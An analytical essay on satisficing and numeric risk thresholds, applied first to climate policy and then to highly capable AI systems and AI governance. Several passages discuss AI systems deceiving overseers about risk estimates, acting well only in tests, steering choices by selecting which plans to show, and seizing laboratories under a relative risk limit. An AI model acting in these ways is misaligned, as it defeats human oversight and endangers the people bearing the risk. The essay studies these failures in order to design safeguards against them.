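All these replies require the planner to have probabilities. Planners working on climate policy and other long-range problems often face "deep uncertainty", in which the evidence is too poor to support a single probability distribution. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision-Making for such cases. In one study, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with technology subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions and looked for policies that did reasonably well in most of them.

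In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine robust satisficing, the rule behind this method. In the version they discuss most, the planner considers every probability distribution that the evidence allows and chooses the option whose expected result is satisfactory on the largest share of them. Robustness and satisficing don't have to go together. Martin Starr's older domain criterion also seeks robustness, but picks the option that is best, rather than satisfactory, on the largest share of distributions.

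The first difficulty is that the planner has to weight the distributions to measure the share on which an option succeeds, and the weights look very like probabilities. Suppose the evidence allows three estimates of a plan's risk of ruin, 0.5%, 0.8% and 3%, with equal weight. The plan meets a 1% limit on two of the three. But if the weights are probabilities, the overall risk is the average, 1.43%, which exceeds the limit.

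Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the weights may not be probabilities, because they would be only if exactly one of the distributions were correct. If the evidence supports nothing more precise than the whole set, no single distribution in it is correct. They aren't sure how persuasive this argument is, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities unknown, which suggests that a correct distribution exists. The argument fails when the planner counts possible futures instead of distributions, since exactly one future will happen.

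The other difficulty is explaining why a planner who wants robustness should satisfice. Simon's reason was that searching takes effort, but here the planner already has the options to compare. Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in voting theory, treating each distribution as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter supports only its favourite option, as in most elections, while under robust satisficing each voter approves every option that is good enough.

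Consider a carbon tax and two hybrid policies that add a small or a large subsidy. The scores are the expected results.

| Share of distributions | Tax only | Small subsidy | Large subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 30% | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| 30% | 50 | 90 | 100 |

The tax is the best option on 40% of the distributions and each hybrid on 30%, so Starr's rule picks the tax, but only because the hybrids split the other 60%. If one hybrid were unavailable, the other would beat the tax by 60% to 40%. With a satisfactory score of 80, each hybrid gets 60% approval and the tax gets 40%, whether or not the other hybrid is available.

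A fixed standard protects against one kind of arbitrariness, because planners can divide a policy into as many variants as they like without changing whether other options meet the standard. Robust Decision-Making, however, usually measures regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one available. Adding an option can then make the previous winner unsatisfactory even if the new option doesn't win. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute threshold.

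The protection doesn't cover where the threshold is set. If a satisfactory score were 95 instead of 80, each hybrid would get 30% and the tax would win again. Mogensen and Thorstad also found no account in the literature of how small a regret has to be to count as small.

By their own account, the strongest obstacle is that although approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite, other voting methods use no threshold and may be better still. A planner could, for example, look for the option that beats each rival on a majority of the distributions. In the table, either hybrid beats the tax by 60% to 40%, and the planner doesn't have to decide what score is satisfactory. Deep uncertainty therefore gives a planner good reason to want a robust plan, but only a weak reason to satisfice.

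The case for a threshold is stronger when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it. It would be a catastrophe because of how bad it is, regardless of the available alternatives. This supports a fixed outcome level, such as survival, but does not determine whether the required probability should be 95%, 99% or 99.9%.

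## Thresholds for systems more capable than humans

An AI system that could plan much better than people would raise two problems about thresholds. Its designers have to decide whether the system should accept any plan that is good enough, and governments have to decide how much risk to accept in letting anyone build it. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. A system that kept every plan below a 1% risk of disaster might be acceptable, but if developers had a 20% chance of accidentally building one that ignored the limit, people could still reasonably object to the attempt.

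### When searching becomes cheap

Simon's main reason for satisficing was that searching takes effort. More computing power reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If each step offers ten options, a system with a million times as much computing power can look only six steps further ahead.

However, the cost of searching supports a threshold that rises as searching gets cheaper. Suppose plans have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a system examines them one at a time at a cost of c each. If its best plan so far scores t, the next one will beat it with probability 1 − t, by an average of (1 − t)/2. The system should stop when this expected gain equals the cost:

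(1 − t)² / 2 = c.

| Cost of examining a plan | Score at which to stop |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 |

A system that can search with one ten-thousandth of the effort should keep searching until it finds a plan within 0.002 of the best possible score, instead of within 0.2. It is still satisficing in Simon's sense, but it chooses almost the same plans as a maximizer. Someone who wants a very capable system to stop at a 95% chance of success, when 99.9% is easily available, therefore needs a reason other than the effort of searching.

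### When the objective may be wrong

One such reason is that people may have given the system the wrong objective. This concern can grow with capability. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the objective and gets the highest possible score, but would be disastrous. A maximizer chooses such a plan whenever it finds one. A satisficer that accepts half of all plans, including the disastrous ones, considers plans in random order and takes the first acceptable one.

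| Plans the system can examine | Maximizer's chance of disaster | Satisficer's chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.02% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 0.02% |

The satisficer's risk stays the same because it usually stops after examining one or two plans, even if it could examine many more. As before, this depends on the order of the search, since a system that started with the highest-scoring plans would find the disastrous ones first.

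A more capable system might also better understand what people want and notice the flaw in its objective. Greater capability therefore strengthens the case for satisficing only if the system's ability to search improves faster than its objective does.

Even an AI whose goals can be fully satisfied could be deadly. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to people who destroy chimpanzee habitat for land and wood, not out of dislike for chimpanzees. An AI that wanted the resources of only a few solar systems would still begin on Earth, and the easiest way to get the rest might leave the planet uninhabitable. This is a sound objection to thresholds that cover only the system's own goals, so human survival needs its own threshold, which brings back the problem of defining survival.

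### Numbers as instructions

A system could also follow a limit because people with the authority to set it have done so. Suppose an airline requires its pilots to land with at least 30 minutes of fuel left. A pilot may be sure that 20 minutes would be enough today and still carry the full reserve. The airline needs a rule that it can check and that still works when a pilot's judgment is worse than the pilot believes. It doesn't have to show that 30 minutes is the best number.

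This justification doesn't weaken as the system becomes more capable, because it doesn't assume that people are better than the system at choosing the limit. The system can believe that a 2% limit on risk would be better than a 1% limit, argue for the change, and obey the 1% limit in the meantime. If no plan meets the limit, the system should report this instead of choosing its own limit.

Satisficing can also leave more of the decision to people, because a system that looks for acceptable plans can offer several, while a maximizer produces only one. But if the system finds 1,000 acceptable plans and shows only three, it may have already made the most important part of the decision. People's control then depends on how the system selects and describes the plans, as well as on whether it obeys the limit.

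A system should obey a threshold because the people who set it have the authority to do so, but their authority doesn't make the threshold a good one. They still have to justify it to everyone who bears the risk.

### The same limit for different abilities

Suppose people acting alone could reduce the risk of extinction to 10% per century at best, while an AI system could reduce it to 0.01%. People could not meet a limit of 1% per century, yet the same limit would allow the system to run 100 times the lowest risk it could achieve. With a population of 10 billion, the unnecessary 0.99 percentage points of risk amount to 99 million expected deaths.

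The obvious remedy is to set the limit relative to the lowest risk the agent can attain, for example at twice that level.

| Agent | Lowest attainable risk | Allowed by a fixed 1% limit | Allowed by the relative limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People acting alone | 10% | No plan | Up to 20% |
| AI system | 0.01% | Up to 1% | Up to 0.02% |

The relative limit always leaves at least one acceptable plan, and it tightens as the system's abilities improve. But to apply it, the system must find the lowest achievable risk, which is the optimization problem that satisficing was meant to avoid. As the permitted multiple of that minimum falls from 2 towards 1, the system comes closer to maximizing the chance of survival.

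A relative limit can also require a system to take power. Suppose the system could cut the risk to 0.001% by seizing control of every laboratory on Earth. The limit then falls to 0.002%. The best plan that leaves people in control has a risk of 0.01%, which exceeds the limit, so the system has to seize the laboratories.

Designers could define "attainable" as what the system can achieve by means that people have approved. The limit would then stay at 0.02%. But somebody has to decide which means to approve, and that decision may matter more than whether the multiple is two or three.

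A better compromise combines a fixed ceiling on risk with a duty to reduce risk further when the sacrifice is reasonable, as in the UK's workplace rules. The system would then have to reduce risk well below 1% when this was easy, but would not have to eliminate the last fraction of a percentage point whatever the sacrifice. As before, people would have to decide what sacrifice was reasonable, and count any loss of human control as part of it.

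### Whose probabilities count

A plan may meet the risk limit by a system's estimate but exceed it by its human overseers' estimate. For example, the limit might be 1%, the system's estimate 0.2%, and the overseers' estimate 3%. The system's estimate may be based on much more knowledge than theirs. But if that estimate alone decides whether a plan is approved, a mistaken or deceptive system can get its own plans approved even when they exceed the limit.

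The safest rule is to accept a plan only if the system's estimate and the reviewers' estimate are both below the limit. The system can then stop a plan by identifying a danger that the reviewers missed, but it can't overrule their concerns. However, people will reject some good plans because they don't understand them, and this will happen more often as the gap in ability grows.

Testing can settle some of these disagreements, but only when the permitted risk is fairly large. By the same arithmetic as for language models, it takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to support a limit of 0.1%, and about 300 million years of failure-free operation to support a limit of 1 in 100 million per year. Running many copies for one year would not be an adequate substitute, because copies can share a flaw and fail on the same day. A system that can tell tests from real use may also behave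 well only in tests.

Very small estimates therefore depend on models, and the chance that a model is wrong can be far larger than the risk it predicts. Suppose a model puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 100 million, and reviewers are 99% sure that the model is right. If it is wrong, they think that the risk is 1%. Their overall estimate is then

0.99 × 0.00000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of the risk comes from the 1% chance that the model is wrong. To bring the overall estimate close to 1 in 100 million, that chance would have to be about one in a million.

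A good forecasting record would give people some reason to trust a system's estimates. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. But good calibration at 10% is weak evidence that a system's estimates for rare disasters are accurate. If a system correctly gives each of 1,000 independent events a probability of 0.1%, about one of them should happen. If the true probability were three times as high, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing at most one. Reviewers also can't check a forecast until the event has either happened or failed to happen, which is too late if the event is extinction.

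### Fixed limits on the risk from AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, derives a limit on the chance of extinction from AI from nuclear safety. He argues in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. A podcast summary by Shortform (2025) gives the 1 in 100 million figure as an annual limit. The heads of three AI companies have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, so Russell concludes that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

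Comparing the figures directly gives an even larger gap, since 10% is ten million times 1 in 100 million. But the comparison is rough, because one is an annual limit and the other an estimate for the whole development of AI.

Extinction should clearly have a stricter limit than a meltdown, but Russell's argument doesn't establish how much stricter. Applying his factor of 10 to 100 to the NRC's proposed limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a core melt would give an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. That factor is also a judgment, since extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people as a meltdown.

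Another difficulty in setting thresholds for AI is that it has no obvious unit of exposure. Aircraft have a natural one in the flight-hour, and the US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview in German, Russell says that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard for AI.

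The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Framework* (2023) compares AI governance proposals partly by whether they include quantitative limits on risk. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, has since urged developers to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. This calculation would make a numerical limit usable, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

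The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, gives the example of limiting existential risk to less than 1% per company per month, which is much higher than Russell's number. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

The AI Futures Project based its risk limit on what might be attainable. Its example covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes over. Regulation reduces that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, this works out at roughly 1% per company per month, which the project acknowledges is enormously high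 compared with the limit for aircraft.

A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises over time as follows.

| Length of the dangerous period | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 30% |
| 18 months | 42% |
| 30 months | 60% |

Companies that slow down to stay below the monthly limit may therefore run a greater total risk. A limit on the whole period would prevent this, as long as nobody renewed the allowance when it ran out. The project also recommends setting several thresholds, for harms ranging from lesser catastrophes to extinction.

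*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both a monthly limit on risk and a limit on delay. Taking most of its inputs from the AI Futures Project, the paper assumes that development takes 18 months at full speed and can slip by 12 months before a rival catches up, which leaves 30 months in total. Without additional safety research, the final system's hazard would be 57 times the monthly limit, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so all of them take about 17 months.

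Both promises are therefore impossible to keep if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Even at 57%, the company might not keep them, because it needs some of its computing power for development.

Gan proposes that the company do only safety research at first, then follow its original development schedule. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a one-year delay it can follow that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan is sure to work, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

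These figures describe one scenario, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk. A regulator that promises both a deadline and a limit on risk should therefore say in advance which one it will give up if the research goes badly. If it keeps the deadline, it can't guarantee that the risk will stay within the limit.

### The risk of waiting

Russell has warned that technology companies are recklessly gambling with humanity's future (Fortune, 2026). Comparisons with Russian roulette are common in this debate. Bostrom (2026) rejects them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. On this view, the acceptable risk depends on how dangerous it is to wait.

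His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, they live for another 1,400 years on average, because their risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if the risk x satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

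which is true for any x below 97.1%. If success adds only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk is 33.3%. Caring less about the distant future also makes a large difference. With the 1,400-year lifespan and a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

Waiting becomes more attractive if safety research is reducing the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death now (1/40), m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k the yearly rate at which the risk from AI falls. Waiting another year costs people the chance m₀ of missing a successful launch, but it makes the launch safer. For someone maximizing life expectancy, these effects balance when the risk from AI is

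p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

p is 18.6% if the risk falls by 10% a year and 3.4% if it falls by 50% a year. The same goal can therefore support very different limits, depending on how quickly safety improves.

The answer changes far more if the goal is humanity's survival instead of the life expectancy of people alive today. Ordinary deaths are then no longer a reason to launch sooner, but the risk of extinction from other causes is. Suppose that risk is 1% per century and a successful launch removes it. For a risk from AI that starts at 20%, the table compares both goals with a fixed limit of 1 in 100 million, treated as a limit on the risk from the launch itself. The risk at launch is in brackets.

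| Yearly fall in AI risk | Wait for longest average life | Wait for best chance of human survival | Wait to meet the fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months (18.6%) | 51 years (0.095%) | 160 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years (3.4%) | 10.4 years (0.014%) | 24 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years (1.0%) | 3.7 years (0.004%) | 7.3 years |

The figures for average life match the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. They show how much of the case for an early launch depends on counting only people alive today. The table also shows that the fixed limit can raise the total risk of extinction. When AI risk falls by 50% a year, waiting 24 years instead of 10.4 raises the total from about 0.12% to 0.24%, because the added background risk outweighs the gain in AI safety. A limit on the total risk, including the risk of waiting, would avoid this.

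Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system becomes ready to launch, when researchers can study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. Tests during the pause can show whether to wait longer, but his model doesn't assume they are very informative. Suppose researchers begin with his seven equally likely risk levels, from 1% to 99%, and a system with risk r fails each test with probability r. If the system passes ten tests without any further safety work, their estimate of the risk falls from 50% to 3.8%. Such tests help researchers reject very dangerous systems, but this result is far from showing a risk as low as 1 in 100 million.

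Pauses can also backfire. Bostrom's examples include research moving to less careful developers, hardware improving so much during the pause that progress afterwards is explosive, and governments building an oppressive system to enforce the ban. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, but they are good reasons to include the effects of a pause in the total risk.

The 97% figure shows a deeper problem with using average life expectancy as the goal. In the model, a launch would also be acceptable if it were certain to kill 97% of people and gave the remaining 3% another 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42 years, though most people would surely object. A constraint on the distribution of lifespans, such as requiring at least a 90% chance that a person lives another ten years, could reject both gambles.

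Haggstrom's main complaints in *Full speed ahead!* are that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and ignores what people actually want. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in return for a chance to live to 1,000, although he cites no survey. He also argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says that his calculations cover only one perspective and don't by themselves support any particular policy. That is a fair defence of the calculations, but it means his 97% is not a proposal for what governments should permit.

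### What developers' frameworks require

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers usually rely on capability thresholds, which specify the capabilities at which a developer must add safeguards. For example, a framework might require stronger security once a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Developers mostly don't state an acceptable probability of disaster.

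*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes capability thresholds as more measurable than risk thresholds but less directly related to the final risk. A model with a dangerous ability that few people can misuse may do less harm than a weaker model that millions can misuse.

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Developers would first decide how much risk was acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because risk estimates were too unreliable. A stated level of acceptable risk would at least give outsiders a standard for asking whether a capability threshold was strict enough.

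Some frameworks refer to "risk thresholds" without giving a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that defines its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers to define risk tiers by a model's capabilities and allows them to add risk estimates, but it doesn't set a maximum probability that all developers must meet.

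Developers also often assess marginal risk, which is how much risk a new model adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. This can let the total risk rise unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk could reach almost ten times the original after 24 releases. Ziosi and colleagues warn of the same drift when developers use each other's models as baselines. Fixing the baseline at a particular date would prevent this drift, but if the risk was already too high at that date, it would still be accepted.

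In other dangerous industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and developers have to show that their products meet the standard, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels for each type of consequence. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) collected the views of 166 experts, who generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone. They also wanted several types of threshold with different purposes.

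Governments may have self-interested reasons to impose a limit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two rival states that can race to build superintelligence or pause. Once the risk of catastrophe is high enough, pausing becomes a state's best response to its rival, even if it cares only about its own interests. The level of risk at which this happens depends partly on the capability gap between the two states. A state that is confident of winning and expects a large prize may accept a risk that people elsewhere would never agree to. The level therefore predicts when states will pause, but it doesn't establish how much risk it is acceptable for them to impose on everyone else.
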